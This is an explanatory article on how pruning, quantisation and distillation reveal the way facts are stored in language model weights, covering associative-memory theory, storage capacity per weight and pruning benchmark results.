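# What pruning, quantisation and distillation show about how knowledge is distributed in language models

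## What it means for knowledge to be spread across a network

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Whatever it can recall without looking things up comes from its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Running a model with so many weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so engineers have found ways to delete many of them, store each one less precisely, or train a smaller model to replace the large one. AI safety researchers are also interested in these techniques, because they want to know which weights hold any dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, and whether that knowledge can be removed.

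Half of a language model's weights can often be removed with little loss, but removing its knowledge of one chosen subject is usually much harder. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set half the weights of models with up to 176 billion weights to zero in a single pass, without retraining, and the models still predicted text almost as accurately as before. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found larger losses in areas such as multi-step reasoning, but on common knowledge benchmarks their models kept about 84 to 93% of the original score with half the weights removed, as long as the pruning method could choose weights from any position. When it had to delete two out of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that suits the hardware, one model kept as little as 61%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied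 models that standard methods had made forget the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, and found that rounding the weights brought most of the knowledge back. Deleting a subject also tends to damage related knowledge, as *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports. However, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a method whose forgotten facts did not return during harmless further training.

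Both findings are easier to understand with a clear idea of what a model's parts are and what it means for knowledge to be "spread" over them.

### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) describes it as the only channel that carries information between the parts of the model across layers and positions.

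A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between tokens, for example from a noun to the numbers for "it" three words later. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream through a second set of weights.

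A single neuron therefore has many weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained small research models with 254 million weights in 16 layers. The stream in these models is 1,024 numbers wide, so each neuron has 1,024 incoming weights and as many outgoing ones. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. In a standard design of this size, the feed-forward network has about 8.4 million weights per layer and the attention heads have about 4.2 million, so roughly two-thirds of each layer's weights are in the feed-forward network.

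Many recent models are mixtures of experts. A layer in these models has several feed-forward networks (the "experts") instead of one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. The design doesn't require each expert to cover a subject, although the name suggests it.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the model. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads, layers or experts, which makes the model easier to speed up but usually reduces its ability more. The share of weights that are zero is the model's sparsity. To decide which weights matter, most methods run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model. Frantar and Alistarh's method works through one layer at a time. It is designed to make the deletions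 that least change the layer's output on that sample, and it adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. Some methods add a short period of further training, known as recovery training. Without it, ability has tended to fall sharply somewhere beyond 50 to 70% sparsity. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that carefully tuned training raises the attainable sparsity well above that range.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The basic rule rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step D:

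Q(w) = D × round(w/D), where D = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in the block of weights that share the step. Suppose that value is 0.8. With 4 bits the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. (The rule gives 17 multiples between −0.8 and 0.8, but working formats drop one because 4 bits allow only 16 values.) If an attempt to remove a piece of knowledge moves the weight from 0.234 to 0.241, the new value also rounds to 0.2, and the edit is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the forgotten novels return because removal methods change the weights very little, to spare the rest of the model, and the edited and unedited models then round to nearly the same values.

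Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Some students begin from random weights, and others begin as a pruned copy of the teacher, as in the pipelines that von Rad and colleagues tested. A student that begins from random weights inherits none of the teacher's, so its success is evidence about what information the teacher's outputs contain, but not about where in the teacher the knowledge was.

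### Distributed, redundant and entangled

The classic definition comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit takes part in representing many items. A network could have either property without the other. The later thesis *Distributed Representation* treats representing many contents over the same space as the essence of distribution, while the AI company Anthropic has argued that the term covers two different ideas with different properties. Having spare copies is a separate property, though people tend to assume that anything spread out must have them.

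Knowledge is *distributed* when it is spread over many parts of the network, so that no small set of them holds it. It is *redundant* when the network stores or computes it in more than one way, so losing one copy does no visible harm. It is *entangled* with other knowledge when the two share weights or representations, so removing one damages the other.

A toy network can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose it has 200 weights and stores two facts, the capital of France and the boiling point of water. To answer a question, the network adds up the weights connected to that question, and the answer is correct if the total is at least 100.

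| Property | Weights behind the capital | Weights behind the boiling point | Effect of setting weight 1 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed only | Weights 1 to 100, each equal to 1 | Weights 101 to 200, each equal to 1 | Capital lost (the total is 99), boiling point intact |
| Redundant only | Weights 1 and 2, each equal to 100 | Weight 3, equal to 100 | Both intact |
| Entangled only | Weight 1, equal to 100 | Weight 1, equal to 100 | Both lost |

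Spreading a fact across many weights does not protect it. In the distributed-only network, the capital is more fragile than it would be in a single weight, because deleting any one of the hundred weights destroys it. The fact is protected only if the network has more weights than it needs to give the right answer. If a total of 60 were enough, any 40 of the hundred could be deleted, and the fact would be both distributed and redundant.

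This explains much of the puzzle. Pruning can remove whichever weights matter least, so it works as long as there are enough dispensable weights anywhere in the network. But a researcher who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology has to find every copy of it and avoid the weights that the model also uses for chemistry.

Hinton and colleagues illustrated the mechanism behind that second difficulty with an example. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes weights that the similar pattern for gorillas also uses, so its predictions about gorillas change too. This side effect counts as generalisation when it is welcome and as interference when it isn't. Deletion has the same side effect. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, in simple regression models, the harm is concentrated on examples similar to the deleted ones. The most direct evidence that entanglement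 causes this harm in language models comes from Wybitul and colleagues. They trained six models with graded amounts of entanglement and used the same methods to remove the same subject from each. The less entangled models were generally harmed less.

Knowledge is *localised* if a small, identifiable set of parts holds it, so whether it counts as localised depends on what we treat as a part. In the distributed-only network, the fact about the capital of France is stored across a hundred weights. But if each part is a block of a hundred weights, exactly one part holds the fact. Hinton and colleagues had this in mind when they called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Different modules handle different kinds of thing, and within a module each item is a pattern over all the units.

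Some units, such as directions in the residual stream, are not visible in the architecture. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's axes, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Imagine a stream of just two numbers, in which a layer records a fact by adding (1, 1). Both numbers change, so the fact is distributed over the stream's dimensions. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same addition becomes (1.41, 0), which changes only one number. The fact was always localised to a single direction. This matters in practice because pruning tools delete neurons and weights, whereas networks appear to represent more features than a layer has neurons, as overlapping directions (an arrangement called superposition). Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, accordingly ask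 whether a skill is local to "prunable" components. A skill may be localised in some other set of units that pruning tools cannot isolate.

### What a removal experiment can prove

Much of the evidence about where knowledge sits comes from removing part of a model and testing what it can no longer do. Researchers call this ablation when they switch off a chosen component. Michaud and colleagues score each component by how much the model's average error on a given kind of data changes when that component is switched off.

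If removing a part makes the model worse, the model needed that part, but the part did not necessarily store the knowledge that was lost. In the distributed-only network, losing weight 1 destroys the network's knowledge of the capital of France, although weight 1 held only a hundredth of it. A part may also do some general job on which every answer depends, such as keeping track of which word is the subject. A drop in biology scores is therefore weak evidence that the part stored biology knowledge until someone has checked whether history scores dropped too.

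If removing part of a model doesn't worsen its performance on a task, either the model wasn't using that part for the task or another part compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such compensation during factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain such apparent repairs differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their experiments on true-or-false judgements, certain components always lower the right answer's score in proportion to the signal from a core component. Suppose the core component adds 10 to that score, an opposing component subtracts 4, and the rest of the model adds 5, for a total of 11. Deleting the core's signal also removes the opposing component's effect, which leaves 5. The score falls by only 6, even though the core supplied 10. Because this can happen without a spare copy taking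 over, mild damage is weak evidence that a network stores something twice.

Compression results need the same caution. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models lose less at the same pruning ratio and takes this as a sign of greater redundancy. The same pattern would appear if the larger models barely used the pruned weights. If a method also adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes, that adjustment may partly explain why pruning does little harm.

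Retraining can help distinguish these cases. Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks that had learned an artificial task, then trained them for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn the task from scratch. Where the ability returned, they concluded that some of the mechanism behind it had survived pruning. Relearning tests apply the same reasoning to *unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. If brief training on the forgotten material restores the knowledge, some of it probably remained.

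When a network quickly relearns deleted material, the material probably survived in it, but the network may also be learning it afresh. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which doesn't. The natural control is a model that never saw the material. If it learns just as fast, the speed is not evidence that the first network retained anything. Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove for neural network models that when associations have distributed representations, relearning some of them also restores others. If that carries over to language models, someone who retrains a model on part of the deleted material could recover more than that part.

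These distinctions matter for three practical questions. The first is whether anyone can locate dangerous knowledge, which means naming a set of parts, in some stated unit, that holds it. If the knowledge is widely distributed, that set may be too large to be useful. The second is whether anyone can remove it, which requires removing every redundant copy while preserving whatever shares its weights. The third is whether researchers can isolate the circuits behind safe behaviour, such as the connected components that lead a model to refuse a dangerous request. To test this, they keep the chosen parts, delete the rest, and check whether the model still refuses, because a neuron may be necessary for refusal without being nearly enough to produce it.

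## Theory and measurements of how weights store facts

The simplest mathematical model of a network that stores facts is the linear associative memory, a single matrix of weights. As in a language model, half the weights can be deleted without losing any facts, but deleting one chosen fact means changing all the weights. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the idea to work by Kohonen in 1972 and note that researchers now use it to model factual recall in language models. One reason for the comparison, described in *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), is that earlier researchers had interpreted a language model's feed-forward layers as memories of this kind, in which "keys" detect patterns in the text and "values" make particular next tokens more likely.

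### Storing fifty facts in one matrix

Each fact is a pair of vectors (lists of numbers). The key k represents the question, such as "capital of France", and the value v represents the answer, "Paris". Suppose there are n facts, every vector has d entries, and each entry is +1 or −1 at random. To store fact i, the memory forms a d-by-d table, written vᵢkᵢᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is entry a of the value times entry b of the key. The weight matrix is the sum of these tables:

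W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Every fact therefore adds +1 or −1 to every weight. To recall fact j, we multiply the matrix by its key:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + the sum over all other facts i of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

The dot product kᵢ·kⱼ multiplies two keys entry by entry and adds up the results. A key's dot product with itself is d, so the first term is the right answer multiplied by d. The second term is interference from the other facts. The dot product of two random keys is a sum of d random signs, which has a standard deviation of √d. With n − 1 other facts, the interference in each entry of the output has a standard deviation of √(d(n−1)). Dividing the signal by this noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

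SNR = d / √(d(n−1)) = √(d/(n−1))

For a width of 1,000 and 50 facts, the ratio is about 4.5. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives the same dependence for vectors with normally distributed entries.

Now suppose we delete weights at random, keeping each with probability q. Each output entry adds up the weights in one row, and about qd of them survive, so the signal falls from d to qd. The interference is now a sum of qd(n−1) random signs, and its standard deviation falls only to √(qd(n−1)), because random errors partly cancel. The ratio of signal to interference is therefore multiplied by √q, so deleting half the weights lowers it by about 30%.

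Rounding adds noise of its own. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of a step D moves it by some amount between −D/2 and D/2. If all these amounts are equally likely, the error has a variance of D²/12. Each output entry adds up qd such errors, which gives:

SNR = √( qd / (n − 1 + D²/12) )

Rounding does as much harm as storing D²/12 extra facts. The largest of a million weights, each the sum of 50 random signs, is typically about 34, so the 4-bit rule from the previous section gives a step of D = 34/8 = 4.25. Rounding the whole matrix to 4 bits therefore does about as much harm as adding D²/12 ≈ 1.5 facts to the 50 already stored.

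The table compares this memory with a store of fifty units that each hold one fact. We read an answer from the matrix by taking the sign of each output entry.

| Share kept | SNR | SNR with 4-bit rounding | Wrong entries per 1,000, without rounding | Facts left with one fact per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.003 | 50 |
| Half | 3.19 | 3.15 | 0.7 | 25 |
| A tenth | 1.43 | 1.41 | 76 | 5 |

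Removing half the units erases half the facts in the one-fact-per-unit store and leaves the rest intact, while the matrix keeps all fifty with a little more noise in each. Even when only a tenth of the weights remain, the matrix's output differs from the correct value in only about 76 entries, compared with nearly 500 for any other stored value, so choosing the closest stored value still recovers every fact.

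### Why a distributed store fails all at once

The matrix holds up so well because fifty facts use little of its capacity. In the 1980s, physicists studied what happens to fuller memories using the Hopfield network, in which every neuron has two possible states and connects to every other neuron. The network stores patterns by the same kind of sum, and recalls one by settling into it from a partial or corrupted version. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) reviews the main results. A network of N neurons can recall about 0.14N random patterns with few errors, but storing slightly more makes it lose all of them at once. Cutting connections at random so that a fraction c remains has the same effect as multiplying every connection by c and adding random noise.

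In *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025) calculated how removing or rounding connections changes the number of patterns a network can hold. The number is proportional to the fraction of connections that remain. If every connection is rounded to one bit, keeping only its sign, the number falls to 2/π of its original value, or about 64%. Both results agree with work from the 1980s on the standard Hopfield network.

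A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 140 patterns when intact, roughly 70 with half its connections, and roughly 90 with only the signs of its connections. A distributed store like this degrades gracefully only while it has spare capacity. The network survives either treatment if it stores 50 patterns, but if it stores 100, either treatment reduces its capacity below that number and recall fails for all the patterns.

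### Removing one fact

To remove fact j from the matrix, we subtract its table, vⱼkⱼᵀ. This changes each of the million weights by 1, but leaves exactly the matrix that the other 49 facts would have produced by themselves. Recall of those facts becomes slightly clearer because there is less interference.

This fact is spread across many weights, but it occupies a single direction. Its table responds only to the part of an input that lies along kⱼ, and its output always lies along vⱼ. Knowledge can be spread over all of a network's weights and still be easy to remove for someone who knows the direction.

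A tool that can only set weights to zero does much worse at removing one fact. Deleting weights at random weakens all fifty facts equally. Deleting the roughly 7% of weights that contribute most to the unwanted fact would cancel its signal, but these are among the largest weights in the matrix, and the other 49 facts would lose more than a quarter of their signal.

Facts are harder to remove from real language models than from this memory. Training adjusts all the weights together until the answers are right, rather than adding a separate table for each fact, so the contributions of different facts come to depend on each other. Related questions also have similar keys. Subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ changes the output for another key in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. This overlap is typically about 3% for random keys of width 1,000 but might be 80% for closely related ones. The change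 helps the simple memory by removing interference, but it damages a trained network, where the other weights already compensate for that interference.

Someone who wants to subtract a fact also has to find its key, and a language model may compute different keys for different wordings of a question. Several layers may also hold part of the fact or a second copy. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that shallow transformers can combine associative memories to store facts with near-optimal efficiency, but large trained models may store them differently. In one respect, the √q rule also overestimates the damage from pruning, since practical methods choose which weights to delete.

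### Superposition

Fifty keys fit easily into 1,000 dimensions, but a language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, though the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In the paper, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image.

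Superposition causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Networks can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The network's nonlinear function turns negative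 values into zero, so it can remove the interference from the larger, negative overlaps.

The experimenters warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) later found evidence that it does, in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Such models must represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions at most. In the matrix that turns the model's final numbers into a score for each token, the tokens' directions overlapped, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. Random keys in the associative memory follow the same rule, so wider models should have less interference. They measured only tokens, though, and more abstract features may be arranged differently.

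Superposition makes single neurons poor targets for removal because some neurons must respond to several unrelated features. Deleting such a neuron slightly weakens each of those features and may not remove any of them entirely.

### How many bits a weight can hold

How many facts a single matrix can store depends on what counts as recall. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* counts a fact as recalled only if the matrix returns an accurate copy of the stored value, and concludes that the number of facts should not greatly exceed the width. Barnfield and colleagues require only that the output match the right answer better than any other in a fixed list of n answers. They prove that, for large random problems, some d-by-d matrix can do this if d² is greater than 2n ln n, and that none can if d² is smaller. For a width of 1,000, the limit is about 46,000 facts.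 Picking one of n answers takes log₂ n bits, so the limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits of information per weight, regardless of the weights' numerical precision.

In a language model, training also shapes the keys and values, so that limit doesn't apply directly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how much trained transformers store. They invented up to 20 million people, choosing each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from known lists, and turned these details into short biographies. They chose the details this way so they knew that each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

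They calculated what a model had learned from its loss, which measures how much probability it gives to the correct tokens. They looked only at tokens that carry facts, since predicting "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. In simplified form:

bits stored per person = 47.6 − the model's loss on that person's details, in bits

For each person, a model scores 47.6 bits minus its loss, so a model that guesses at random, with a loss of 47.6 bits, scores zero. A second term rewards learning which names exist. Allen-Zhu and Li added up both terms over all the people and divided by the number of weights.

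When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored a peak of about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million weights, whatever their depth or width. Models that had to learn no more than 1.8 bits per weight learned almost everything. For example, the facts about 100,000 people, including their names, amount to about 5.8 million bits, so a model with about 3.2 million weights should be enough. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per weight.

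The models could also do more than repeat the biographies. After further training on questions about half the people, they could answer questions about the other half, and accuracy dropped noticeably only in models at the very limit of their capacity. Leaving out all the feed-forward layers made almost no difference when each fact appeared 1,000 times. Attention layers can therefore store facts, although they may store fewer when feed-forward layers are present.

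Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the weights of their trained models, using 1,000 biographies as calibration data. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect, even on models already at full capacity. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, a loss of more than half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using a different definition. They measure how much of a text a model has memorised by how many fewer bits it takes to write the text down with the model than without it. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without the model, each token takes 11 bits and a sequence takes 704. If training raises the probability of the correct token to one half, the token takes only 1 bit with the model, so the model has memorised the other 10. Random sequences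 contain no patterns to learn, so all of the saving must come from memorisation.

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They defined capacity as the highest total across dataset sizes and found it to be about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,000 sequences. Doubling the training precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits did not store anything.

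The two teams counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the language of the biographies. They found that capacity fell slightly when each person had only one fixed biography, and suggested that memorising sentences wasted some of the weights. Morris and colleagues counted every token, and their data had no grammar to learn. They also trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, enough to repeat a dataset of 100,000 sequences about 20,000 times.

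Other tasks give different figures. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small transformers stored 2.9 bits per weight when they learned a random table of integers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which seems reasonable for well-trained models, but there is no single constant. These figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, since training may not find the best arrangement. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measured small sets of weights added to existing models, reports that its estimates are also too low because the training was short and the method does not count sequences that the model has only partly learned.

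### What a nearly full store means for compression

If each weight can hold at most about 2 bits, both before and after pruning, then a full model must lose about half its stored information when half its weights are removed. A model that stored only 1 bit per weight could in principle keep all of it. So a model that keeps its facts after losing half its weights was probably not storing as many as it could.

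The biography models lost more than half of what they stored when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Lack of room cannot explain this, because a 4-bit weight can hold up to 4 bits of information, twice what the models stored per weight. The associative memory doesn't explain it either. Its rounding step grows with its weights, and 4-bit rounding would reduce its capacity by only about 3%, however many facts it held. More likely, training had tuned the weights to work together at a finer precision, and errors built up from layer to layer. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training, and *Linger and Lose* (2026) applies their test to models trained at low precision from the start.

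Exact details seem especially easy to lose. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), rounding a model's 410 million weights to 4 bits each removed nearly three-quarters of its ability to repeat training text word for word, but a little under half of its general ability to predict text.

It isn't clear how close the language models in everyday use are to their storage capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than it could memorise, but a huge training set doesn't guarantee that a model fills its capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text biographies of people who rarely reappeared, their models learned almost nothing about those people. The models also stored up to 20 times less about the people who did reappear, when each fact about them appeared only 100 times.

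How full a model is may also affect how hard its knowledge is to remove. Morris and colleagues found that once the amount of real text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and began to do better on new text. They mention a theory that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples. If so, individual facts would be harder to remove from a full model, because many of them would depend on the same shared patterns.

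A full model has little room for spare copies, since storing a fact twice uses twice the space. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that their models stored knowledge "in a not-so-redundant manner". When they removed the last layer from nearly full models, the share of knowledge lost could be much greater than that layer's share of the weights. They gave no figures for this experiment, and such a loss doesn't prove that the last layer stored the missing facts. Even if they are right about their own models, a language model with room to spare could keep several copies of a fact.

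## Which abilities fail first when individual weights are removed

Removing weights weakens some of a language model's abilities more than others, but studies disagree about which fails first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that models forgot facts well before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Von Rad and colleagues found that factual knowledge survived best and multi-step reasoning suffered most. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, found no fixed order. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams tested, but some comes from how pruning methods choose which weights to remove.

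### How SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights

Most of these experiments used either Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT or a simpler method called Wanda. Both prune one layer at a time and try to minimise the squared change in its output on the calibration text. If W is the layer's weight matrix, X holds its inputs and Ŵ is the pruned matrix, that change is:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Kurz, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, set out the score that each method gives to a weight. Suppose we delete a single weight w, which multiplies input j. The output changes by w times that input, so the size of the change is:

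Wanda score = |w| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of the input over the whole calibration text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of size 1, and a weight of 0.2 multiplies an input of size 4, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

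SparseGPT also allows for the fact that other weights can compensate:

SparseGPT score = w² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where H = XXᵀ

The matrix H records how strongly the inputs overlap, and [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of its inverse. If the inputs don't overlap, SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's. Suppose instead that two inputs of size 1 have a dot product of 0.9, so they are nearly interchangeable. Deleting a weight of 0.3 from one of them causes a squared error of 0.09. Raising the other input's weight by 0.27 reduces the error to about 0.017. SparseGPT therefore treats the weight as more dispensable than Wanda does, and adjusts the other input's weight after deleting it.

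Both scores depend on how active an input is in the calibration text, usually a sample of ordinary web pages, and neither measures how important a weight is for a particular fact or skill. An input that equals 1 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest is about 32 times smaller by Wanda's measure than an input that equals 1 on every token, so its weight has to be about 32 times larger to get the same score. Weights that a model uses only for unusual subjects are therefore likely to be removed early, even if no other weight can replace them.

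### Recalling facts and reading them from the prompt

Jin and colleagues pruned two OPT models and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. To test a model's recall separately from its use of information in the prompt, they asked questions in three ways. In closed-book tests, the model had to answer from memory. In open-book tests, the prompt also contained a passage with the answer. In "overriding" tests, the passage gave a made-up answer, and the model had to repeat it instead of the true one.

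Another test checked whether the models could learn a rule from the prompt. Each prompt contained 32 examples, each pairing four whole numbers with a label, and the model then had to label a new set of numbers. The rules were random, so facts from training were of little use.

For each task, they reported how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% relative to the unpruned models (for example, from 60% to below 57%).

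| Task | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 30% or 40%, depending on the question set |
| Answering from a passage | 50% or 60%, depending on the question set |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts memory | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 examples | 60% or 70%, depending on the type of rule |

When the researchers made one of the rule-learning tasks so hard that even unpruned models could barely learn it, aggressive pruning still did little further harm, so these tasks did not survive merely because they were easy. The result for contradictory passages is harder to interpret. One pruned model became 9.7% more accurate on that task, as we would expect if pruning had weakened the remembered answer that conflicts with the one in the passage. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore be a side effect of forgetting.

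Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern. Jin and colleagues could compare the OPT models by size because all of them were trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but on open-book questions the drop stayed within 5% even at 6.7 billion weights. This fits the idea that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can store. The comparison can't show where the larger model stores its facts, because the models were trained separately.

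In one experiment, Jin and colleagues tested whether location matters by pruning either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers of a LLaMA model. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights hurt closed-book accuracy 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The comparison is uneven because this model's feed-forward layers have about twice as many weights. But the same imbalance made no difference to rule learning, so recall seems to rely more heavily on the feed-forward layers.

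### Knowledge tests and reasoning tests

Von Rad and colleagues compared knowledge with multi-step reasoning, rather than memory with reading. Their knowledge score averages five multiple-choice tests. Their reasoning score averages two sets of maths problems, which the model has to work through in writing, and one multiple-choice science test. Each score is a percentage of what the uncompressed model achieved.

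In the table, figures before the slash are for LLaMA-3.1-8B and figures after it are for Qwen-2.5-7B. AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant are quantisation methods. The Minitron and Low-Rank Clone models are distilled students that began as reduced versions of their teachers.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Other languages and bias | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 84 / 90 | 40 / 79 | 68 / 93 | 73 / 84 |
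| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 86 / 93 | 48 / 76 | 74 / 94 | 88 / 69 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 61 / 83 | 31 / 51 | 52 / 63 | 44 / 71 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 68 / 85 | 30 / 47 | 59 / 64 | 52 / 73 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100 / 99 | 87 / 95 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 / 99 | 81 / 99 | 90 / 96 | 89 / 91 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97 / 100 | 88 / 97 | 82 / 92 | 96 / 96 |
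| Minitron, fewer layers | 92 / – | 47 / – | 66 / – | 49 / – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95 / – | 61 / – | 65 / – | 45 / – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – / 92 | – / 57 | – / 94 | – / 91 |

Pruning hurt reasoning more than knowledge in both models. For LLaMA under Wanda, the 95% confidence intervals are 82 to 85 for knowledge and 32 to 48 for reasoning, so chance can't explain the gap. The instruction-following scores are much less certain because they come from only 300 prompts. LLaMA's score of 73 under Wanda has an interval of 52 to 94. None of these scores is a guide to safety, because safety had almost no correlation with overall performance.

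These results are partly compatible with those of Jin and colleagues. Copying a name from a passage or choosing a label takes a few tokens, whereas solving a maths problem can take hundreds. Copying could be easy for a model, recall harder and long calculations harder still. The two studies do conflict over recall, which looks fragile in one and robust in the other.

### Guessing and multiple choice

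Part of the explanation is that a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. One of the five knowledge tests, MMLU, has exam questions with four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA's weights with Wanda, its score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Dividing one by the other suggests that 66% of its knowledge survived. Subtracting the score for guessing gives a lower figure:

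(40.6 − 25) / (61.4 − 25) = 15.6 / 36.4 ≈ 43%

The same correction lowers LLaMA's overall knowledge score from 84% to about 72%. The average stays fairly high because the model kept much more of its score on the other four tests. Two of them measure common sense more than recall of specific facts, with questions about everyday situations, such as what is likely to happen next or how to use a household object. The model kept 80% and 85% of its above-chance score on those two.

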